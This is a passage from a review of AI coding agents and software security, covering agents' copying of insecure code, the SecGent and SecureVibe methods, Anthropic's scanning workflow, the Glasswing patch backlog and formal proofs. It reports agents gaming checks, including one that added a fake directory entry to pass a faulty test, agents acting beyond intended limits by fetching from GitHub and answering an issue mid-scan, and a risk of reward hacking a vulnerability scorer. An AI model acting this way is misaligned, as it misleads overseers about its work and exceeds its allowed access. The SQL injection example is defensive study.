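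Agents had to study the surrounding code to complete the C and C++ tasks, which probably explains why they copied more from it. The researchers started with 804 faults whose repair touched a single function, then drew the 20 tasks from the 253 for which software found sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The 35-point gap is therefore a fair warning for new code that has a close counterpart in the project, but not for every change.

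Agents apparently copy particular insecure patterns from the code around them, rather than becoming careless because that code is bad. In the web tasks, neighbouring code whose flaws were irrelevant to the new application made little difference, even when the agent had instructions to follow its style.

Instructions changed the size of the C and C++ gap but did not close it. Telling agents to follow a project's existing structure and style, as many teams do, widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general security reminder, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the fault in all attempts in the safer copy and 68% of attempts in the other. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code. It seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code.

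Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific fault in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and 76.5% of the answers cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. The agents rarely mentioned a problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the fault in 11.8% of its final messages, Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

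Asking a quick second question after the code is finished therefore looks worthwhile. However, 69.9% is a recall figure, since the researchers asked the question only of agents whose code was vulnerable. Its false-alarm rate on secure code is unknown, and Microsoft Research's *BlueCodeAgent* notes that models tend to flag safe code as unsafe. A reviewing agent should have to demonstrate any fault it reports with an input that triggers it.

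These results suggest that a team should fix old flaws before adding new features, as Sun and colleagues recommend. They point out that every vulnerable copy an agent adds becomes another example for the next agent to follow. In the web tasks, the effect grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five. A large project may have more known flaws than anyone can fix before the next feature is due, but the copying was specific enough that the team can start with the flaws most relevant to that feature. For example, it should repair the existing file-upload pages before asking for a new one, but can leave a memory fault in an unrelated component until later. Telling the agent to follow the project's style makes sense after the repairs, because it will then spread the secure pattern.

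### Retrieved advice and tests written in advance

When a project has no good example to copy, a tool can supply security knowledge from outside, most obviously by searching a collection of guidelines or past repairs and adding the closest matches to the request. This often breaks the program. When Yu and colleagues tried SecGuide, a system that retrieves security guidelines, GPT-4o's functional pass rate on CWEval fell from 80.7% to 33.6%. CodeGuarder, which retrieves examples of vulnerable and repaired code, lowered Sonnet 5.5's joint pass rate from 81.2% to 69.6% when Al Mamun and Uddin tested it.

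Al Mamun and Uddin designed their own system, SecGent, to prevent this. It works in six steps:

1. **Find the likely weaknesses.** A specification rarely mentions attacks, so searching the Common Weakness Enumeration with its wording works badly. SecGent first has a model imagine an insecure version of the requested function, then adds this text to the search. It selects five records from a catalogue of 944, which it has reworded in terms a programmer would use.
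2. **Write the tests.** A testing agent reads the specification and the five records, and writes one functional test and one security test. SecGent freezes both before any code exists, so the tests can't drift toward whatever the code happens to do.
3. **Write the code.** A coding agent works from the specification and the same records, without seeing the tests.
4. **Run the tests** on the code in a fresh, isolated environment.
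5. **Propose a repair.** If a test fails, the coding agent receives the error message and tries again, at most twice.
6. **Keep or discard the repair** according to a fixed rule.

The rule represents each result as a pair (*f*, *s*), where *f* is 1 if the functional test passes and 0 if it fails, and *s* is the same for the security test. A repair with the result (*f*′, *s*′) replaces the current version only if *f*′ ≥ *f* and *s*′ ≥ *s*, and at least one of the two is higher than before. The rule therefore accepts a change from (1, 0) to (1, 1) but rejects a change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which removes the vulnerability by breaking the feature.

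CWEval's language-preference task, where a line break in the visitor's text can add lines to a message header, shows what the system is meant to achieve. Given a plain request, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B stored the text unchecked in all five attempts, which worked and was vulnerable. With retrieved weakness descriptions but none of SecGent's other steps, it wrote the over-strict check described earlier, and four of the five attempts failed the functional tests. With SecGent, the model checked for the dangerous characters and nothing else:

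```
if (infoContent.includes('\r') || infoContent.includes('\n')) {
    return header;
}
```

Here `\r` and `\n` are the two characters that can start a new line. If either is present, the function returns the header unchanged. Four of the five attempts passed both of the benchmark's own tests, which SecGent never has access to.

On the 48 tasks that Al Mamun and Uddin gave to both SecGent and Claude Code, using the same model, SecGent had a joint pass rate of 93.3%. Claude Code, when asked for secure code, had a rate of 87.9%. With five attempts per task, the difference is 13 attempts out of 240. The advantage may well be real, since SecGent also came first with each of four open models, but nobody has shown that it extends from CWEval's short functions to a large project.

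SecGent's tests contributed less to Sonnet 5.5's gain than its retrieved records, which tell the model which weaknesses to consider. On all 119 CWEval tasks, the model scored 81.2% with a plain request, 89.4% with the records but no repairs, and 92.1% with both. The repairs mainly fixed broken programs. Across the five models, SecGent kept 291 repairs, and 71 of them turned a failing solution into working, secure code. In 66 of those cases, the original code hadn't worked. The repairs made another 11 solutions worse.

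The 11 failures show the danger of letting a model write its own tests. One task was to list a directory's contents as the standard command `ls -l` does. The generated test wrongly expected the directory's own name in the list. The original code was correct but failed this test, so the coding agent added a made-up entry with the directory's name, and this repair met the rule for acceptance. Half of the failures from the four open models involved a security test that only unsafe code could pass. One of these tests required ten bytes from a block of memory five bytes long.

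Running a test checks the code independently of the model, but the model may have written the wrong expected result into the test. Someone should read the tests, which are much shorter than most programs. A team can also run a security test on a deliberately vulnerable version of the function and on a repaired one, and discard the test if it gives the same result for both. Al Mamun and Uddin suggest this check as future work.

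SecGent needs a moderate number of model calls. For each solution, it makes four calls to find the weaknesses and at most five to write the tests, code and repairs, while a plain request takes one. It makes fewer calls if the code passes on the first try.

### Training a model to write secure code

The methods so far leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also train it to write more secure code. SVEN, from 2023, trained a small set of additional numbers to steer an existing model towards secure code, and SafeCoder, from 2024, included secure and insecure examples in ordinary fine-tuning. Studies from that period usually graded security with a single static analyser and tested functionality on a separate set of tasks. Their results therefore don't show how often the same program both worked and was secure, and they are hard to compare with current scores.

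Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In SecCoderX, the security score comes from a second model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. This second model can score code for which nobody has written an attack, but the model being trained may learn to write vulnerable code that the scorer rates as secure. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores code by running functional and security tests instead.

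They began by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks where both had produced working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk and test for it. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage in security tended to be larger on tasks where its advantage in planning was larger (a correlation of 0.50). For testing, the correlation was only 0.19. The two models differ in many other ways, so these correlations suggest what to train but don't show that the training will work.

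Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller model on 1,648 examples. Most were complete coding tasks, 938 of them with security guidance and 505 without. Another 110 examples taught the model to write security tests, and 95 taught it to infer the unstated security requirements of a request.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model makes eight attempts at each task. An attempt scores −1 if it produces no change to the code, −0.75 if the change can't be applied and −0.5 if it fails both sets of tests. Working but vulnerable code scores 0.5, and code that passes everything scores 1. The training signal for an attempt is its advantage over the others at the same task:

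advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two attempts pass everything, four work but are vulnerable, and two fail both sets of tests. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.54, so the advantages are about 1.15, 0.23 and −1.61. In this group, training makes vulnerable code slightly more likely, because it scores higher than the broken code. If the two failures had worked but been vulnerable, the mean would be 0.625 and every vulnerable attempt would have a negative advantage. Training therefore pushes hardest towards security once the model can usually make the program work.

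The method also needs some successes to learn from. About 30% of attempts passed everything on AutoBaxBench, a set of web-application tasks, but only 15% did on PatchEval-Gen, which asks for features in real projects. For tasks where success is rare, Wang and colleagues developed an alternative that uses hints. One copy of the model is given a description of the vulnerability to avoid, and training pushes a second copy without the description towards choosing the same next fragment of text at each step.

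| Joint pass rate of Qwen 3.5 35B | AutoBaxBench | PatchEval-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuned on secure solutions only | 27.9% | 9.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the full mixture | 32.2% | 12.7% |
| Full mixture, then reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 14.0% |
| Full mixture, then hints | 32.9% | 15.3% |

The gain on AutoBaxBench is large, and most of it came from fine-tuning. On PatchEval-Gen, the best result is two points above the untrained model, little more than the variation between runs. Training only on examples of secure code didn't reliably make the model's code more secure. On PatchEval-Gen, the model then wrote more working programs but fewer secure ones, perhaps because a finished program doesn't show which of its lines are there to stop an attack.

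The skills transferred to some extent. The joint pass rate on BaxBench rose by up to 6.9 points. On SusVibes tasks involving weakness classes absent from the training data, it rose from 7.7% to 19.2%, though the model still failed about four out of five of those tasks. The model also improved at ordinary programming, gaining up to 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real projects. Security training evidently doesn't have to reduce general ability.

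Few software teams will do this training themselves. It requires a model whose weights the team can change, hundreds of tasks with working attacks, and powerful hardware (Wang and colleagues used eight Nvidia B200 chips). Teams that rent a closed model depend on its developer to do the training. A team that can do it should first try the reminder and the threat model on its own tasks, since they may help as much with far fewer resources.

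### Removing whole classes of fault

The methods described so far make an agent more likely to write secure code, but a team can also make insecure options unavailable. It can give the shop a database function that accepts only a fixed command and a separate list of values, and have an automatic check reject any code that calls the database another way. An agent then can't paste a visitor's name into a command, whatever its training or instructions. Similarly, a YAML loader that always rejects tags would have prevented Kimi-K3's failure. A shared permission check that refuses every request by default would help with access control, though somebody still has to decide who may see what. Such functions also give agents a secure pattern to copy.

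Python, Java, Go, JavaScript and Rust prevent memory faults in ordinary code, whereas C and C++ do not. Rust also suits the low-level, speed-critical work that usually calls for C. Its compiler tracks which part of a program controls each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. If a Rust program tries to read the tenth item in a list of five, it stops instead of reading whatever lies beyond the list.

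Memory safety solves only part of the problem. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, agents had higher joint pass rates in C (30.0%) than in Java (17.8%), Go (13.9%) or PHP (10.4%), which are all memory-safe. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the mix of tasks. Nearly all the C tasks concern memory faults, which models avoid best, while tasks in the other languages mostly involve injection, access control and file handling. Memory faults account for 24 of the benchmark's 150 vulnerabilities. If every working solution to those 24 tasks had been secure, the joint rate across all six models would have risen from 21% to roughly 30%, assuming that solutions to them worked as often as solutions to other tasks. Memory safety would help more with an image decoder or a network driver, where memory faults are the main danger, and hardly at all with a web shop that already runs on Python.

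Choosing Rust for a new component is easy if the team can read it. Existing C code is harder because it has to be translated. A mechanical translator can convert C line by line, but the result tends to keep C's unchecked memory access inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler does not enforce all its rules. A language model can restructure the program so that it needs few such blocks, but it may also change what the program does.

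A team can check a model's translation of C into Rust in two ways that don't rely on the model. The Rust compiler rules out most memory faults in code outside the `unsafe` blocks, so the less code left inside those blocks, the more protection the team has gained. The team can also run the old and new programs on the same large set of inputs, including malformed ones generated by a fuzzer, and investigate every difference in behaviour. Some differences will be improvements, such as stopping cleanly where the C program read beyond its memory. Neither method will find a missing permission check, because a faithful translation will lack it too.

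## Using models to find and fix vulnerabilities in existing code

An old vulnerability endangers new code as well as the program it is in, because agents copy flaws from the code around them. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes how security teams use the company's Claude models to find and fix these flaws. A team first writes a threat model and builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system that agents can attack safely. It then finds, verifies, triages and patches vulnerabilities. The team repeats these steps because a model finds different flaws on each run, and repeated runs can find new ones in a large program even when the code hasn't changed.

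Most of Anthropic's figures come from unnamed teams and lack sample sizes, and Anthropic sells the models. The figures are therefore more useful for understanding how each step can fail than for estimating how often it will.

### Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

A model can draft the threat model from the program's code, documentation and past vulnerabilities, and then interview someone who knows the system. The team stores the threat model in a file with the code. For the online shop with the injectable order page, it would record, for example, who may see which orders and that only trusted staff can edit the settings file.

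Without this file, the model has to guess which users the shop trusts. It might report that whoever edits the shop's settings could read every order, which is true but harmless if those people already run the database. Or it might mistake the order page for an internal staff tool and ignore the flaw in it. Developers catch the first mistake when they review the finding, but the second may stay hidden until somebody attacks the page.

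One team investigated why developers were rejecting 40% of its findings. The proofs of concept worked, but the attacks fell outside the project's threat model, so the developers didn't regard them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls this a 40% false positive rate, but it is a share of flagged items, which this report would describe as 60% precision. Another team reported that about 90% of findings were exploitable in systems with a well-defined threat model. The two teams had different code and perhaps different standards, so the threat model may explain only part of the gap.

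Past security fixes also help models find remaining vulnerabilities. One team condensed hundreds of old fixes into short descriptions and asked the model whether each fix was complete and whether developers had applied it everywhere else it was needed. The team found three exploitable flaws in an hour.

### A safe place to attack

One team told its model that it had no network access when it did, and the model found that it could fetch material from GitHub. Another team's agent answered a GitHub issue in the middle of a scan. Anthropic therefore recommends that teams enforce the limits technically, by downloading and building everything the program needs, saving a copy of the environment, and then cutting off all network access except the connection to the model.

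Agents can also test suspected vulnerabilities in the sandbox, but only if it resembles the real system. One team's scan reported a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the one in use. An engineer found the mistake by reading the agent's transcript. Agents can also miss real faults if the sandbox lacks the system's database or message queue, and can mistake harmless faults for exploitable ones if it lacks the login gateway. The shop's sandbox needs the same database version and defences as the live site, plus invented orders for several customers.

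When a system is too complicated to copy, a team can still have a model read the code, but the team should expect to spend longer on verification.

### Separate agents for finding and checking

Discovery produces a list of suspected vulnerabilities, each with a description and preferably a proof of concept. Anthropic advises telling the agents what the system is and what counts as a worthwhile finding, but not how to search, because long checklists led to fewer novel findings. It also advises giving each agent a different part of the program. One team that added more agents and areas of focus got a large number of reports, most of them duplicates.

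The agent assigned to the shop's order page finds that the code puts the visitor's name directly into a database command. It writes a script that sends `' OR '1'='1` as the name and prints the reply.

A second agent then tries to prove the finding wrong. The two jobs conflict because discovery should favor recall and report anything plausible, while verification should favor precision and reject whatever an attacker couldn't use. When Anthropic asked its discovery agents to verify their findings too, the agents discarded real vulnerabilities that a separate verifier would have confirmed.

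The verifier works in a fresh environment with the code and the finding, but without the first agent's reasoning, which may contain the mistake the verifier needs to catch. Suppose the first agent overlooked a function that rejects names containing punctuation. Its account of how input gets from the web form to the database would still be convincing, and a verifier that read it might agree. A verifier that has to trace the path itself is more likely to notice the function.

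According to Anthropic, adding a verifier told to disprove each finding roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings. Also requiring the verifier to build a working proof of concept brought that rate close to zero. Anthropic does not report how many real vulnerabilities these checks threw out. "Exploitable" also has a narrow meaning here, because a proof of concept shows only that an attack works in the sandbox, not that the owner considers it a problem. The team whose developers rejected 40% of its findings also had working proofs of concept.

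A vulnerability may be real even if the agent's proof of concept fails. The agent may lack skill, or the attack may depend on timing or on a setting that the sandbox lacks. If the shop's sandbox database were empty, for example, the attack string would return no orders even though the page is vulnerable. Anthropic recommends keeping such findings and marking them as unproven, so that a person can look at the most serious ones. For the same reasons, a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code is safe, and ruling out a vulnerability requires a proof.

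### Putting the findings in order

Triage turns confirmed findings into a short list of repairs, ranked by urgency, with somebody responsible for each. Without it, engineers receive several reports of the same flaw under alarming labels. Several teams told Anthropic that engineers who get many reports, most of them useless, stop trusting the reports and may then miss the urgent ones.

To remove duplicates, a team has to compare causes. Suppose the agents also report that any visitor who types Smith's name sees Smith's orders. Both findings involve leaked orders on the same page, but one comes from pasting input into the query and the other from not checking the visitor's identity. The team can confirm this by repairing the query and rerunning both scripts. The injection stops working, but the second script still prints Smith's orders, so the second finding needs its own repair. If one repair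 had stopped both, they would probably have been the same flaw.

Anthropic has the model answer questions before it rates a vulnerability's severity, such as whether an outsider can reach the code, whether the attack requires a login and how many users it would affect. As a starting point, an attack with no preconditions and no login is critical or high. An attack that has one or two preconditions or requires a login is medium, and one that has three or more preconditions or requires local access is low. The injection on the order page requires only a web browser, so it goes to the top of the list.

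Models tend to rate severity too high when they lack this context. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers may have some interest in a lower rating, but they also know much better than Claude how people use the software.

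### Patches that pass their tests

Before changing the code, the patching agent writes a test that fails on the current version. For the shop, the injection test described earlier works. If it passed on the vulnerable page, it would be testing the wrong thing. The team keeps the test after the repair to catch any later change that brings the flaw back.

A patch can pass this test and still be wrong. Here are three possible repairs to the order page:

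| Patch | `' OR '1'='1` | `' or '1'='1` | Customer Smith | Customer Smith-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject any name containing `OR` | Blocked | **Attack works** | Works | Works |
| Accept only letters | Blocked | Blocked | Works | **Rejected** |
| Send the name separately, through a placeholder | Blocked | Blocked | Works | Works |

All three fixes stop the original attack and still find Smith. The first is useless because SQL commands are not case-sensitive. The second blocks customers who could use the page before.

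Anthropic recommends four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. The program builds and the new test passes.
2. The original proof of concept no longer works.
3. The program still passes its old tests.
4. A fresh discovery agent attacks the patched code and fails.

The fourth check would probably catch the first patch. The third would catch the second patch only if somebody had written a test with a hyphenated name. One team told Anthropic that its most common problem was overly restrictive patches that broke connections with other services. Before accepting a patch, a team should therefore add tests of legitimate but unusual use and have someone who knows the system review the patch. Asking for the smallest change that removes the cause makes the review easier.

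Rerunning the attack is still worthwhile. One security tester's tool generated patches of very uneven quality, but the patches improved sharply once the tool had to run the proof of concept against each one.

The agent then looks for variants of the flaw, first copies of the same code and then other flaws of the same class. For example, if the order page pastes input into a query, the refund page may too. The team adds what it learns to the threat model for use in the next scan.

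The best-known estimate of how often passing patches are wrong concerns ordinary bugs. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) re-examined AI agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench. When they ran the developers' full test suites, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also generated new tests to compare the patches with the human repairs, and 29.6% behaved differently. Some differences were harmless, but on inspection more than a quarter of the divergent patches were certainly wrong. Current models may do better, but a security patch has to meet a higher standard because attackers will search for inputs it fails to handle.

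CodeMender, a repair agent that Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, combines several of these checks. It runs tests, fuzzing and static analysis on each patch, and a separate model compares the old and new code to check whether the patch removed any existing behaviour. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and people reviewed every patch before Google submitted it. CodeMender can also rewrite code to remove a whole class of fault. In the image library libwebp, for example, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks.

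### Firefox and SQLite

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar process used on a very large program. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code, but got too many false alarms. It now has agents build and run a test case for each suspected flaw. Each agent searches one file on its own temporary machine, and the system compares the results with known bugs.

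In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. *Hardening Firefox With Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla credits the increase to better models and better techniques for using them.

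Some of the bugs had survived years of fuzzing, and one was 20 years old. Another involved table cells that span all the remaining rows of a web page's table. The model's test case added more than 65,535 rows, but Firefox stored the number of rows in 16 bits, which can't hold a number that large.

Mozilla usually rates a bug as high-severity because a test case triggers a memory error, without requiring a complete attack on a browser. It assumes such errors are exploitable because checking would take time its engineers could spend on repairs. This is sensible for a team that intends to fix the bugs anyway, but it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview found 180 ways to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages in restricted processes, so an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws. The count of 271 bugs includes only those Mozilla fixed, so it doesn't show how many reports the engineers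 rejected.

The agents' logs also record many failed attempts to escape the restricted process by tampering with objects that other parts of the browser share. Human researchers had escaped this way in the past, but Mozilla had since frozen those objects by default. That one design change removed a series of flaws that the team would otherwise have had to find and fix one by one.

In an early result of this kind, which Frontier Model Forum singles out, Google's agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown vulnerability in the database program SQLite in 2024. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before it had appeared in an official release. Google's team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time.

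### Why so many findings remain unpatched

Automated systems can write patches quickly. In August 2025, seven of them competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They searched real open-source projects for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. DARPA reported that they found 54 of these and patched 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers' checks decided whether a patch counted, but in an ordinary project a maintainer has to understand the report, agree that it matters, review the patch and release a new version.

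Anthropic's work on open-source software has run into this limit. The company scans widely used projects with its own models and reports what it finds, alongside Project Glasswing, a programme begun in April 2026 that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. Anthropic (2026) lists these totals for 2 November on a public dashboard:

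| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched, of the 5,087 reported | 629 |

Findings pile up both before and after they reach the maintainers. The firms confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic reported after review. Some were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic also acknowledges holding back many confirmed bugs because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. The delay gives others time to find the same bugs. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, and an attacker could just as well have found it first.

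Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), calls Glasswing's record "a staggering failure". The review relies on Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which had 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

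Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Glasswing* that the dashboard lists 629 patches, almost three times as many as the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as patched if a patch appeared after the report, but doesn't explain why the ledger lists so many fewer. The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 between the two reviews, so the figure of 15 new fixes probably reflects how Anthropic updates the ledger. The critics are still right about the scale of the problem, since even 629 patches cover only 12% of the reported findings.

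Anthropic's main defence is that patches take time. This was a good answer in May, when many of the reports were new, but it is weaker now. Even if all 629 patches fixed findings among the 1,596 reported by 22 May, 61% of those findings would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the 90-day deadline Anthropic then used. Some of the 1,596 may since have turned out to be duplicates, which would lower that percentage a little.

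The two sides also disagree about how many findings are real. Anthropic reports a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, which is the precision the outside firms measured in the 6,376 findings they reviewed. These are 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the more severe ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The rate measures how often the model described a real bug, including duplicates of known bugs and bugs that a maintainer decides not to fix, so a smaller share of the reports will be useful to maintainers.

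Results were much worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, examined five findings from Mythos Preview and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. By November, curl had published 34 later reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck counts 19 that the project decided were not vulnerabilities, six that it confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities and nine that it had yet to assess.

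VulnCheck attributes the later reports to a service that Anthropic opened in October for projects that want findings immediately, without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports. The 94.2% comes from reviewed findings, so the curl figures, which cover a single project, don't contradict it. They do illustrate how much work human review can save a maintainer.

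Duplicate reports added to that work. Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by early October, but by 2 November it counted only 3,225. It explains that it stopped counting the many reports that turned out to duplicate its other findings. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports of flaws that Anthropic had already found, a failure that triage should prevent.

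Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already struggling with bad reports from other users of AI. Mozilla notes that prompting a model to find a "problem" takes much less time and effort than answering the resulting report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) argues that the quality of reports has improved greatly, and cites the academic benchmark CyberGym, on which the share of vulnerabilities that models found rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Better reports still take time to handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches, according to a company statement that longform.social quotes. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of them.

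Two other criticisms are weaker. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company withholds details and asks for trust. But publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and the ledger offers a partial substitute. It contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each finding's full description, which lets outsiders later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the description, but not that the flaw is real. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. That could be because the flaws were of little use to attackers or because defenders repaired them first.

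Fixes come much faster where the owner of the software runs the search and pays for the repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers fixes to Anthropic's own systems, though a "security issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability. Project Glasswing partners also repair their own products, but those repairs don't appear on the dashboard.

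Careful checking may help outsiders too. Cornelißen runs a small service that cross-checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 open-source projects. He attributes the difference from Anthropic's results to the checking, but maintainers can also handle 120 reports far more easily than 5,000. Both explanations support scanning no faster than the team can verify findings and maintainers can fix them.

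Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the time maintainers have to fix flaws reported from 1 January 2027. It replaces the 90-day deadline with a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, after which the company aims to publish details. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaws. But if a project has nobody free to write the patch, the main effect is that the details become public while the software is still vulnerable.

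## Proving that code is free of certain faults

Testers can find faults by attacking a program, but they can't prove that none remain, however many attacks fail. Formal verification can rule out a stated kind of fault through a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program has a stated property. The proof covers every input within its scope, including those no tester would think of.

### A proof about one line of code

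Suppose the online shop keeps a customer's past orders in a list of `n` items, and a C function returns the one at position `i`:

```
int get_order(int *orders, int n, int i) {
    if (i < n) return orders[i];
    return -1;
}
```

C counts positions from 0, so the valid positions in a list of *n* items are 0 to *n* − 1. Reading any other position returns whatever lies next to the list in memory. A tester who tries positions 0, 3 and 500 on a list of five sees nothing wrong, because the function correctly refuses position 500.

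To verify the function, someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of the property to prove. Here, the property is that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* whenever the program reads `orders[i]`. The proof has to derive both inequalities from what the code guarantees at that line. The `if` guarantees that *i* < *n*, but nothing guarantees that 0 ≤ *i*, so nobody can finish the proof. That missing guarantee is also the bug, since −1 passes the check and makes the function read memory before the list. With the condition changed to `i >= 0 && i < n`, both inequalities follow immediately for all of the roughly four billion values that `i` can usually take.

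Even this small proof assumes that the list has *n* items, so a complete proof must also cover the code that calls the function. It also assumes that `<` and `if` do what a programmer expects. Proofs about real programs therefore rest on a machine model, a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the computer's memory. Loops add most of the difficulty, because the proof needs a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after every pass, and there is no general method for finding one.

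A small program called a checker then reads the proof and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Rocq, Lean and Isabelle are widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs. The checker applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because if the model makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

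The checker's rejections also help the model improve its proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days, by running the checker on each attempt and using the errors to revise the next one. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

Formal verification used to take so much human labour that almost no one could use it. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). By 2009, researchers had proved that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires. According to Kleppmann, this took 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day for each line of C.

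### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a joint project with Theorem, a formal-methods company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which took a few weeks. The work on each one went roughly as follows:

1. **Take an existing fuzz test.** Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source software. For each library it has one or more harnesses, short programs that take a block of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions.
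2. **Turn the test into a specification.** A fuzzer runs the harness on many inputs and waits for a crash. The specification requires that the harness exit normally on *every* input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).
3. **Compile the harness and library** into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. The proof is about these instructions, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it.
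4. **Write the proof.** Claude writes it in Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
5. **Repair what can't be proved.** If some input does crash the program, the specification is false and no valid proof exists. Claude then patches the bug and proves the patched version.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them.

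EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 harnesses, which it calls entry points, in the 123 libraries. Each program runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove, so a missing proof may mean only that the program was too hard.

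Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files (CVE-2026-56132). Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the changed version, so people who run the released version aren't covered until the maintainers accept the patch. That can take as long as any other repair.

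The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. According to OpenNET, a typical program has 18,000 instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. The new proofs took a few weeks and the seL4 proof took 20 person-years, but this comparison exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do and the new proofs show only that programs don't crash.

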